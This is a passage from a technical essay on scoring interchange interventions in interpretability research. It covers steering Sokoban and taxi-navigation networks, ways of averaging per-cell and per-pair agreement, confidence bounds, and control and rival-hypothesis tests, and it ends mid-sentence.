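A model that predicts single moves almost perfectly can still make far more errors on sequences. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models to predict Othello moves, each with and without earlier training on text. With the full set of synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on single moves, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when it had to produce two moves in a row. If the second move were as easy as the first, the combined error would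 have been below 0.2%. These tests involved no interventions, but the same gap could appear after a swap.

### Steering Sokoban networks

Three studies of Sokoban networks report scores similar to action agreement. Like the Othello experiment, they edited activations directly instead of copying states between runs. The expected move was the direction the researchers wrote into the network, not the output of an algorithm run on a swapped array. Their scores measure how well part of a network controls its moves, which is only some of what an interchange intervention tests.

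Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction in which the agent would. To steer the network, they made the smallest change to a square's activations that raised the probe's output for a new direction to a chosen strength and set its outputs for the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. They used levels from a set of hard puzzles that a greedy player can't solve.

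| Probe | F1 | Action changed as intended, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on it worked less often.

The "best case" column counts a situation as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The team used this measure because the network often did not push a box where it would make the level unsolvable, such as against a wall that it could not leave. The averages count each direction separately, so they use 24,000 data points, while the best cases use 8,000.

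Some of the increase comes from having three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed in 87% of situations, which is more than the reported 82.5%. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The higher scores alone are therefore not evidence that the network avoids deadlocks, though it may well do so. One could test that explanation by comparing success rates for directions that cause a deadlock with those for directions that don't.

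The average is closer to action agreement, because the researchers named one move in advance. It is still a favourable estimate, since they searched for the edit strength that worked best. Edits that were too weak had no effect, and edits that were too strong caused random moves.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* scores whole routes. The researchers built 25 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long path for pushing a box to its target. They reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. By default, the agent took the short path. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short path at every step, and added a direction at the start of the long path until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long path, so a network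 unaffected by the edit would score 0.

They edited each of the network's three layers separately. For comparison, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives averages over five probes, with standard deviations for the random ones:

| Layer | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
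| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

Random edits often pushed the agent onto the long path, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can make it less attractive. The results of random edits also varied widely between probes. The clearest evidence for box plans therefore comes from layer 3, where random edits rarely worked. In layer 1, the trained edits did better than random edits by 25 points, which is less than two standard deviations of the random results. The 200 levels come from only 25 designs, so they are not 200 independent tests.

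The agent-direction edits succeeded in over 90% of these levels, compared with an average of 7.1% in the 2024 study. The results don't necessarily conflict. The handmade levels offered two workable plans, and the researchers edited several squares, repeating some edits at every step. The 2024 study used hard levels, where most alternatives to the planned move are bad, and edited only one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that agent-direction edits reliably determined which path the agent took in a simple level with two equally good paths. When they stopped forcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

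In their later path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's own channels instead of using probes. For each of 10,000 moves, they counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action, so the results are comparable to the "best case" figures. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box channels alone and 53.2% for the agent channels alone.

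Two other groups of channels scored even higher. One holds the next action at the agent's square, and edits to it succeeded in 98.9% of cases. The other spreads that action across the whole grid, where the network's final layers can read it, and edits to it succeeded in 99.7%. But these channels carry only the move that the network has already chosen. If a network stores its chosen move before output, edits to that stored move should succeed close to 100% of the time, whether the network searched, followed a simple rule or recalled a memorized answer.

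The same would happen in the 3×3 example if the researcher swapped the variable "next move" instead of the distance map. The agent would go right, but the researcher wouldn't learn how it normally decides to. To test whether the network uses the map, the researcher has to swap the map and let the network calculate the move.

A separate experiment in the path-channel study gives better evidence that the network relies on a stored plan. At each step, the team erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels, which include the next-action channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

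## Combining scores over cells, steps and input pairs

Suppose a researcher tests two networks with 100 swaps each, on arrays of 10 cells that should all change. The first network gets every cell right on 90 swaps and every cell wrong on the other 10. The second gets exactly one cell wrong on every swap. Both have a per-cell agreement of 0.9, but the first has an exact-match score of 0.9 and the second has a score of 0.

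The two networks need different follow-up. For the first, the researcher should look for what the 10 failed pairs have in common, such as long corridors or a goal in a corner, and for the second, check whether the wrong cell is always in the same place, which could indicate a fault in the read-out or the alignment map. A histogram of the 100 per-pair scores would distinguish the networks, with bars at 0 and 1 for the first and a single bar at 0.9 for the second.

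### Pooled and per-maze averages

Every pair in this example has 10 changed cells. Usually the number varies, and then there are two ways to average. If pair $i$ has $n_i$ changed cells and the network gets $k_i$ of them right, then over $M$ pairs

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{per-pair} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The pooled average is the chance that a changed cell picked at random from the whole experiment is right. The per-pair average is the chance that a cell is right when the researcher first picks a pair at random and then picks one of its changed cells at random.

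Large mazes dominate a pooled average. Suppose all cells change, and a network gets every cell right on 50 pairs of 3×3 mazes but only half the cells right on 50 pairs of 30×30 mazes. The pooled average is 0.50 and the per-pair average is 0.75. Separate figures for the two sizes describe the result better than either average.

Pooling can weight input pairs differently even when all the mazes are the same size. In the earlier 8×8 example, moving the goal sideways changed twice as many distances as moving it diagonally, so pooling would count the sideways pair twice as heavily even though it is no better a test. Averaging per pair weights the pairs equally, but then a pair with only two changed cells, which can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, counts as much as one with 64. The per-pair average is still the better default because most claims are about how a network handles mazes, and because its uncertainty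 is easier to calculate.

The choice between averaging scores and pooling counts can matter even more for frontiers. Suppose a network misses the single frontier cell at the start of one search and marks all 7 frontier cells correctly in another. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.5, while pooling the counts gives 7 true positives and 1 false negative, for an F1 of 0.93. Pooling also avoids the 0/0 that arises when a search has ended and the network correctly marks no frontier cells, but these correct answers then add nothing to the score.

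### Breaking the average down

Grouping pairs by their number of changed cells helps explain a low exact-match score. If exact match drops as this number grows but per-cell agreement stays the same, the drop may be due entirely to the extra cells.

Distance from the goal can matter for a different reason, as a study of a navigation network shows. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. They found a two-dimensional part of its activations that encodes the direction of the goal, which they call the goal compass, and they removed it. The network still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it reached far fewer goals:

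| Moves from start to goal | Rides | Reached goal, unaltered | Reached goal, compass removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 31 | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 | 50 | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 | 115 | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 | 466 | 94% | 23% |

The altered network reached about 30% of its goals when all 662 rides are pooled, and about 46% when the rates of the four groups are averaged. The pooled figure is lower because 70% of the rides are in the farthest group. The same intervention would have looked much milder on a test set with mostly short rides.

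For a search array, the researcher should also report scores by search step. For example, breadth-first search on an open 8×8 grid with the goal in a corner takes 14 steps to reach every cell, and each step fills in between 1 and 8 cells. The researcher could swap in the source run's map before each step in turn and read the result one step later. A network that just copies the map forward would then miss only the newly filled cells, so it would get 93% of cells right, averaged over the 14 steps, without computing any distances. It would score 0 if the researcher counted only the cells due to be filled at each step.

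Scores should also be broken down by the number of steps between the swap and the reading. If errors grow with this number, they are spreading from cell to cell, as in the earlier example where one wrong corner made two neighbours wrong. If errors grow with the step of the swap but not with the delay afterwards, this suggests that the network handles the late part of a search badly.

Some failures appear only when the researcher groups results by two variables at once. In a test with unusually distant goals, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi was both at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its goal in only 5.4% of the states it visited. These states accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. Grouping by distance alone or by step alone would have mixed them with many easier states.

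### Mean and worst case

After choosing a measure of similarity and a distribution of interventions, a researcher must also choose a statistic to combine the results into one number. Geiger and colleagues leave this choice open too, though the statistic is usually the mean. In one of their examples, a simple model rounds two numbers down to multiples of 10 and adds them, and they compare its answer with the true sum, also rounded down. The answers differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and are otherwise equal. The mean error is therefore 4.5, although no pair of inputs produces that error, and the worst-case error is 10.

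*Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, first defines error by the worst case. A high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if its prediction is within $\alpha$ of the truth for every permitted intervention and every setting of the external conditions. The paper also gives looser definitions for when the conditions have known probabilities. One averages the error over conditions for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another replaces the average with the probability that the error is at least some threshold $\beta$, for users who worry about serious errors but not small ones.

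The two networks from the start of this section come out differently under each measure, with the share of wrong cells as the error:

| Measure over the 100 pairs | All wrong on 10 pairs | One wrong cell on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of pairs with at least 1 cell wrong | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of pairs with at least 5 cells wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

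The third row is 1 minus the exact-match score, so exact match is a threshold measure with a threshold of one cell. The first network does better on exact match, while the second does better on the largest error and the five-cell threshold.

A mean score describes a typical swap from a particular distribution, even if some swaps fail completely. A worst-case score supports a stronger claim about every swap in a set, but it can depend on cases that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction to leave such cases out. The ideal gas law, for instance, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium, and someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest. For a maze solver, such a case might be a swap that creates a distance map no search could produce. The researcher can exclude these swaps, but should do so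 before seeing the results.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, also take the worst case by default, because it is robust, though their framework permits a mean or a weighted average. They show that the result depends on which interventions the maximum is taken over. In a simulated model of lung cancer, they searched for the best way to match a simple model to a detailed one, using the worst-case error over a broad set of interventions and then over a narrower set. At the three levels of an intervention on environmental factors, the simple model gave cancer probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. The match chosen with the broad set gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438 in the detailed model, and the match chosen with the narrower set gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807, which was closer at every level.

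The broad set led to a compromise between many interventions. Similarly, an alignment map chosen for its worst-case score over swaps of the distance map, the frontier and the parent array might represent the distance map less well than one chosen for distances alone.

Worst cases are also hard to estimate from a sample, because the largest error among the swaps tried may be smaller than the largest error overall. If a network fails on 1% of pairs, the researcher needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested a wrong hypothesis about transformers built to rank the items in a list. The hypothesis gave a different answer only when the first item was the smallest, which becomes rarer as the list gets longer. The number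 of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list. In their experiments, their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, uses the mean because it is easier to estimate from a sample.

In a small maze, the researcher can find the exact worst case by testing every pair of goals instead of a sample. An open 8×8 grid, for example, has only 4,032 ordered pairs of different goals. But the worst array out of thousands will probably contain several read-out errors, so the researcher should compare it with the worst array from the same number of unaltered runs. Exact match doesn't work as a worst-case measure, because one failed pair brings it down to 0.

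### Successes at least once, usually and always

A compromise between mean and worst case is to group the swaps, for example by the goal in the source input, and count how many groups meet some standard. Beckmann and colleagues did this for intersections in Manhattan. They first averaged the network's activations over many visits to an intersection to find a pattern, or feature, that identifies it. They then chose two intersections, each one move away from the same destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the activations and added the second's. The edit counted as a success if the network chose the move that leads to the destination from the second intersection.

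The edit added a vector instead of copying a state from another run, so it was not an interchange intervention, but the problem of combining results is the same. The team tested 4,202 intersections in 24,877 scenes, or about six scenes per intersection:

| Standard | Intersections that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one scene | 4,172 | 99.3% |
| Success in more than half the scenes | 3,951 | 94.0% |
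| Success in every scene | 2,764 | 65.8% |

The first standard is easy to meet by luck. In a smaller test of 200 scenes, adding the feature of a random intersection produced the right move 8% of the time. With six independent attempts at that rate, 39% of intersections would succeed at least once, but only about 0.05% would succeed more than half the time. The 94.0% is therefore much better evidence that the features work than the 99.3%.

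The third standard is hard to meet even if every feature works well. In the same smaller test, the intended edit succeeded in 93.0% of scenes. If every intersection had exactly six scenes and each scene succeeded independently at that rate, 65% of intersections would succeed every time, which is very close to the observed share. The 1,438 intersections with at least one failure therefore don't necessarily have faulty features.

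Under the same assumptions, only about 0.6% of intersections would succeed in half their scenes or fewer, but 6.0% did. Some features may work poorly everywhere, or some intersections may have had only one or two scenes, so that a single failure was enough to miss the standard. A researcher who groups swaps by source goal can rule out the second explanation by giving every goal the same number of base inputs.

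### How many pairs are enough

The first network produced 1,000 decoded cells. If they were independent samples, the usual 95% interval for its per-cell agreement would be 0.9 ± 0.019. But its 10 cells always succeed or fail together, so the experiment contains only 100 independent results, and the correct interval is 0.9 ± 0.059. In general, if an array has $m$ cells and the errors in any two cells have correlation $\rho$, treating the cells as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With 64 cells and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 2.7.

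The researcher should therefore calculate one score for each pair and build the interval from those scores. If several pairs share a maze, even the pairs are not independent. The researcher can then repeatedly draw whole mazes at random from the experiment, with replacement, recalculate the average each time, and build the interval from the spread of those averages. A claim about a design or a training method needs several trained networks, however many mazes are used. Regan and colleagues found in their maze experiments that separately trained copies of the same design can perform very differently.

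Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives methods for calculating how much a score from an intervention experiment can differ from its true average. The researcher first has to declare the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions over which that average is taken. The simplest method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent results between 0 and 1 whatever their distribution. After $n$ results, the true average is within

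$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an interval of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 737.8$$

The researcher needs 738 pairs. Halving the width takes about four times as many, or 2,952. The formula works for exact match and for the per-pair average of per-cell agreement, but not directly for a pooled average, where the pairs have different weights.

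For action agreement, all 738 pairs must be informative. In the earlier corridor example, the two goals lay in the same direction 82% of the time, so the researcher would have to draw about 4,100 random pairs to find 738 informative ones. This takes little extra compute, because only the high-level model has to run on the discarded pairs.

### Stopping early

The Hoeffding interval is valid only if the researcher chooses the number of pairs in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 pairs and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled by luck. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average. The researcher can then check as often as they like and stop at any time.

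One way to build such a sequence is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which makes each interval wider. To measure how many extra runs this requires, Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with an exact copy of itself. The two always agreed, but this method needed 4,172 runs to establish an agreement of at least 0.95, compared with 738 for a sample size fixed in advance.

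A second method, based on betting, needed only 125. For each possible value $v$ of the true average, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets on whether each result will be above or below $v$. After $n$ results $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, the gambler has

$$K_n(v) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - v)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If $v$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any value for which the money reaches 20. When the results hardly vary, wrong values make the gambler rich quickly, so the interval narrows much faster than Hoeffding's, which takes no account of how much the results vary.

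Researchers may also want to test more of the pairs where they expect failures. The plain average then describes the wrong distribution, so each result needs a weight. Suppose difficult pairs make up 10% of the declared distribution but half of the tests. Each difficult pair gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each easy pair gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the network succeeds on 60% of the difficult pairs and all the easy ones, the weighted score is 0.96 instead of 0.80. In Asiaee's experiments, this kind of sampling usually confirmed high agreement more slowly than ordinary random sampling.

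### The same network under weak and strong swaps

Confidence intervals do not account for a poor choice of interventions. Asiaee made simplified versions of the digit network by keeping only some of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether each version responded to swaps as the original did. In each swap, every remaining unit had a fixed probability of having its value replaced with its value from another image. The table shows the agreement for two ways of simplifying the network, merging units and removing the units whose activations vary least.

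| Method | Units kept | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Merging units | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Merging units | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing low-variance units | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| Removing low-variance units | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Removing low-variance units | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |

With a swap probability of 0.1, most of these versions passed a threshold of 0.90, and the best needed only 64 runs under the betting method. With a probability of 0.5, all of them fell well short of the threshold. The swap probability also affected the comparison between methods. With 128 units, merging was clearly ahead at 0.1, but at 0.5 the other method was ahead by 0.01, far less than the uncertainty of ±0.046.

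For search arrays, the equivalent choices include how many cells to swap, at which step, and how far apart to place the goals. Replacing one cell in ten at random is a mild test that leaves most of the base map in place. Replacing half the cells usually creates a map that no search would produce. Neither result predicts the effect of replacing the whole map, so researchers reporting a score should state how they drew the swaps and, ideally, give results for several intervention strengths.

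### All the scores side by side

The five imperfect responses to the 3×3 swap show how much information a combined score would discard. The table brings together the results for the decoded map and the agent's move:

| Response | Exact match | All cells | Changed cells | Unchanged cells | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | yes |
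| Swap ignored | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | no |
| All values doubled | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | yes |
| Only nearby cells updated | 0 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.28 | yes |
| Correct map not used | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The pattern of scores is different in every row.

Now suppose the researcher adds up exact match, agreement on the changed cells and action agreement, either with equal weights or with half the weight on the move and a quarter on each of the others:

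| Response | Equal weights | Half the weight on the move |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Swap ignored | 0 | 0 |
| All values doubled | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Only nearby cells updated | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Correct map not used | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The response in which the agent doesn't use the map at all ranks first with equal weights but fourth under the second weighting. Very different networks can also get the same total. Under the second weighting, a network that computes a perfect map on every pair but never uses it scores 0.50, as does a network that responds perfectly on half the pairs and ignores the swap on the rest.

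Separate averages still don't show whether the successes occur on the same pairs. If exact match and action agreement are both 0.8 over the same informative pairs, the network could have both the right map and the right move on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. The researcher can find out by counting the pairs with each combination of right or wrong map and right or wrong move. Many pairs with a right map and a wrong move suggest that the network does not use the map where the researcher read it. Many with a wrong map and the right move suggest that the errors in the map don't affect the move, or that the move doesn't come from that map.

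No published study appears to report exact match, per-cell agreement and action agreement together for a search array swapped between runs. Several studies have done part of this. Shen and colleagues reported correct cells and fully correct mazes, but they restricted attention and made no swaps. Taufeeque and colleagues edited plan channels in a Sokoban network and scored the effect on the agent's next action, but not on the plan the network formed afterwards.

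Beckmann and colleagues measured both an internal state and moves after interventions, though the state was a single position rather than an array. In a separate experiment from the one that changed the taxi's position, they inserted an intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features grew the most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. This resembles reading an array after one more step of the algorithm. Because they scored states and moves in separate experiments, the results do not show how often both were right after the same edit.

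### Ranking many candidates

Sometimes a researcher needs a single number. A search for the right alignment map may cover 10 layers and 10 steps of the network's computation, giving 100 candidates, which is too many to compare by hand across seven columns. Learning a rotation by gradient descent also requires a single quantity to optimize.

The average agreement on changed cells, calculated per pair, is a reasonable choice. Exact match gives most poor candidates a score of 0, so it is little help in deciding which to improve. Action agreement would favour any place where the network stores its chosen move, such as the next-action channels in Sokoban. Agreement on changed cells gives credit for partial progress but not for leaving the base map unchanged. It can still favour a map that the network never uses, so the researcher should check the other scores for the leading candidates.

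The score should match the purpose of the search. Zennaro and colleagues used two measures of error to choose between versions of a simple health model. One measured how well the simple model's predictions agreed with the detailed model's, and the other how much detail was lost by working through the simple model. The measures selected different versions, and each version did better at the task its measure was designed for.

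The candidates should also share one high-level model. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, a model linking smoking to health has an error of 0.385, while a model with only one state has an error of 0 because it makes no predictions that could fail. Ranking by error alone would select the one-state model. Similarly, a coarse version of the distance map that records only "near" or "far" has an advantage over the full map before any testing.

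Picking the best of many candidates also inflates its score. If 100 candidates each had a true success rate of 0.5 and the researcher tested each on 100 independent pairs, the best would score about 0.62 by luck. Asiaee suggests dividing the allowed chance of error by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and an interval of ±0.05, this raises the requirement from 738 pairs to 1,659, and all the candidates can use the same pairs. Testing two candidates on the same pairs also makes them easier to compare, since a difficult pair tends to lower both scores. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, the scores of two simplified networks differed by 0.033. The betting method gave an interval of ±0.016 for that difference, which was narrow enough to separate the networks, but Hoeffding's interval of ±0.067 was too wide.

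A simpler approach is to use one set of input pairs to choose a candidate and a fresh set to report its scores. The researcher needs to compute only the ranking number on the first set. Because only the chosen candidate is tested on the second set, the researcher can report all its scores there without correcting for the 99 rejected candidates.

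## What a wrong hypothesis can score

Suppose that after a swap, a network's decoded map agrees with breadth-first search in 7 of 9 cells, or 78%. If the maze has a single wall in the right place, a network that ignores walls would score the same. The researcher can interpret the 78% only by knowing what networks that do not run the algorithm would score on the same pairs. A high score from such a network is a coincidental fit.

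The usual controls are a run with no swap, a swap of a random part of the layer, an untrained network, a map with its cells shuffled, and a rival algorithm. Each rules out a different explanation, so a network can pass one and still fail another.

### No swap and random swaps

The easiest control is to score the unaltered base run against the predictions for the swapped run. This shows how much agreement comes from the base and source being alike. On changed cells, the score should be close to 0. If it isn't, either the network got the base maze wrong or there is a bug in the code that computes the predictions.

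A better score after a swap does not show that the right information caused the improvement. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on small transformers that had learned to predict symbols from a random process. The process moves between four hidden states, each with its own symbol probabilities. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced the activations at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. The network's output should then match the symbol probabilities of the matching state. X measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

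When the symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, the mismatch was 0.785 with no replacement, 0.323 with the right cluster's average and 0.938 with a wrong cluster's average. The improvement therefore depended on the inserted state. The equivalent test for a maze copies the map from a run with a third goal and scores the result against the original source. If agreement rises as much as it did with the correct source, the swap is only disturbing the base map.

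A random swap tests the location rather than the content. If the alignment map assigns the distance map to $k$ of a layer's $d$ dimensions, the researcher copies a random $k$-dimensional subspace from the same source run to check whether any swap of that size would have worked. On average, a random subspace carries over a share $k/d$ of the squared difference between the two runs' activations, so if $k$ is half of $d$, the control transfers half of that difference and may score well.

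Swapping the chosen subspace can also change the activations more than swapping a random one of equal dimension, so the researcher should match the size of the change too, as X did with random activations. A single random subspace may score unusually high or low by chance, so the control needs many draws. In the Sokoban experiments, for instance, the results of edits with untrained probes varied widely between probes.

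### Untrained networks and shuffled maps

An alignment map learned by gradient descent can exploit structure in a network that training did not create. To measure this effect, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on a network with the same design but random weights. The researcher must fit a new map to this network. The old map would probably fail on it, but that failure would not show what the fitting procedure can achieve.

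Geiger and colleagues ran this control in their 2023 paper on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Their untrained, random networks had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance. In small networks, fitting a rotation did not raise IIA above that level. But the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, presumably because a larger layer contains more random mechanisms that the search can use. The untrained network therefore has to be the same size as the trained one.

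X's results show how much the choice of control can matter. In a second test, without swaps, X counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another and compared these rates with the real transition probabilities of the process. The table gives the mismatch, so lower is better:

| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
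| Easily | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one. Someone who compared the trained network only with shuffled or random labels would have missed this and concluded that training had produced the structure. Training made a clear difference only in the moderate setting.

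A researcher can shuffle the cells of a search array in two ways. Shuffling each decoded map separately gives the chance agreement that Cohen's kappa corrects for. The other way is to apply the same rearrangement to the high-level model's maps in every maze and train a new read-out to predict the rearranged maps. If the new read-out scores as well as the original, it may have just memorized which map goes with which goal, which is no harder after the rearrangement because each goal still has one map.

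All these controls can be passed by a trained network that runs a different algorithm.

### A rival that ignores walls

We can add a thin wall to the 3×3 example, between the top middle and top right cells in both the base and source mazes, so that an agent can no longer step directly between them. One hypothesis is that the network computes walked distances, as breadth-first search does. The rival hypothesis is that it ignores walls and adds the number of rows and the number of columns between each cell and the goal.

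```
base                  source                source
walked distances      walked distances      wall ignored
0   1 | 4             4   3 | 0             2   1 | 0
1   2   3             3   2   1             3   2   1
2   3   4             4   3   2             4   3   2
```

The two source maps differ only in the top left and top middle cells. The agent is in the top middle and chooses between left and down, because the wall blocks the way right. On the true map, the cell to the left contains 4 and the cell below contains 2, so the agent should go down. On the rival map, both cells contain 2, so the two moves tie.

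Scores against the true source map are as follows, with averages for the shuffled map:

| Decoded map | All cells | Changed cells | Cells where the hypotheses differ | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked distances | 9/9 | 7/7 | 2/2 | down |
| Wall ignored | 7/9 | 5/7 | 0/2 | left or down |
| No swap | 2/9 | 0/7 | 0/2 | left |
| Source map shuffled | 2.1/9 | 1.6/7 | 0.6/2 | down in 43% of shuffles |

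The rival is far above the other two controls, even on changed cells. Only the fourth column separates it completely from the true map. If $A_i$ is the array that the main hypothesis predicts after swap $i$ and $A'_i$ is the rival's prediction, that column uses the cells

$$R_i = \{\, c : A_i(c) \neq A'_i(c) \,\}$$

The researcher should report how often the network agrees with each prediction on these cells. If the network agrees with neither, it may be running a third algorithm.

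Without the wall, $R_i$ is empty. On an open grid of any size, the walked distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns, so both hypotheses predict the same map and moves. Testing more open grids would narrow the confidence interval but would not distinguish the two hypotheses.

Adding walls at random may not help much either. An open 8×8 grid has 112 places for a single thin wall. With the goal in a corner, 98 of them leave every distance unchanged, because each cell still has a route of the same length. The other 14 are in the goal's row or column. A wall directly beside the goal changes the most distances, but only 7, so the rival still gets 57 of 64 cells right, or 0.89. Before looking at the network, the researcher should therefore run both algorithms on many candidate mazes and select those where the predictions differ most.

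Selecting for different maps does not guarantee different moves. In the walled 3×3 maze, the rival sometimes predicts a tie where the true map gives one best move, or the reverse, but the two hypotheses always share at least one acceptable move. A network that ignores the wall and breaks ties by going down would therefore pass the test of action agreement from the top middle. Extending the wall to separate the centre from the middle right cell fixes this:

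```
walked distances      wall ignored
6   5 | 0             2   1 | 0
5   4 | 1             3   2 | 1
4   3   2             4   3   2
```

An agent in the centre should now go down, but the rival map sends it up. The rival map's agreement also falls to 5 of 9 cells.

A rival hypothesis can also have a legitimately high score if it overlaps with the correct one. Geiger and colleagues scored three hypotheses on the same trained network. With 8 of the first layer's 16 dimensions for each variable, the hypothesis that the network computes both equalities had an IIA of 1.00, the hypothesis that it computes only the left pair's equality as a separate step had 0.90, and the hypothesis that it stores the first object had 0.52. The second score is high because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the 0.52 is a better example of what a wrong hypothesis scores here.

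### Grid distance and straight-line distance

Fang and Rajan compared two such hypotheses for a network that does in-context reinforcement learning, meaning it learns a new task from a record of past moves and rewards without changing its weights. Their three-layer transformer received a record of an agent exploring an open 5×5 grid, followed by a query cell, and had to give the best move from that cell. Each cell appeared as ten random numbers, redrawn for each task.

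They decoded values based on straight-line distance with less error than values based on the number of steps, and took this as evidence that the network had learned the grid's layout. Both decoders were linear and read the activations for the query cell. The data came from 600 tasks, 90% for training and 10% for testing.

The comparison is needed because the two kinds of distance are so similar. On an open 3×3 grid with the goal in a corner, their correlation is 0.96, so a decoder can predict either one fairly well from activations that encode the other. A lower absolute error can be misleading, however, because small errors are easier to achieve when the values span a narrower range. At $\gamma = 0.8$, straight-line values on a 5×5 grid run from 0.28 to 1, while step-count values run from 0.17 to 1. Comparing the share of variance that each decoder explains would be fairer.

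Other results also suggest that the network works out a direction from two positions rather than tracing a route. By the second layer, Fang and Rajan could decode the query cell's coordinates and the direction from there to the reward. Preventing the second layer from using records near the query cell or the reward made its decisions worse, while removing the records in between had little effect.

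On an open grid, stepping to the neighbour with the smallest straight-line distance always follows a shortest route. The hypotheses would differ only in how they break ties, so the network's moves could hardly have distinguished them. A swap test would need a grid with inner walls.

### What a flexible alignment map can fit

Sometimes the coincidental fit comes from the alignment map. The simplest maps give each high-level variable its own neurons, but *Parasite Features* (2026) describes this as typically too strong an assumption for deep networks. Researchers therefore usually learn a rotation of the layer's activations and swap some of the new coordinates between runs. A rotation is linear and reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows reversible non-linear functions.

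In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on this function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

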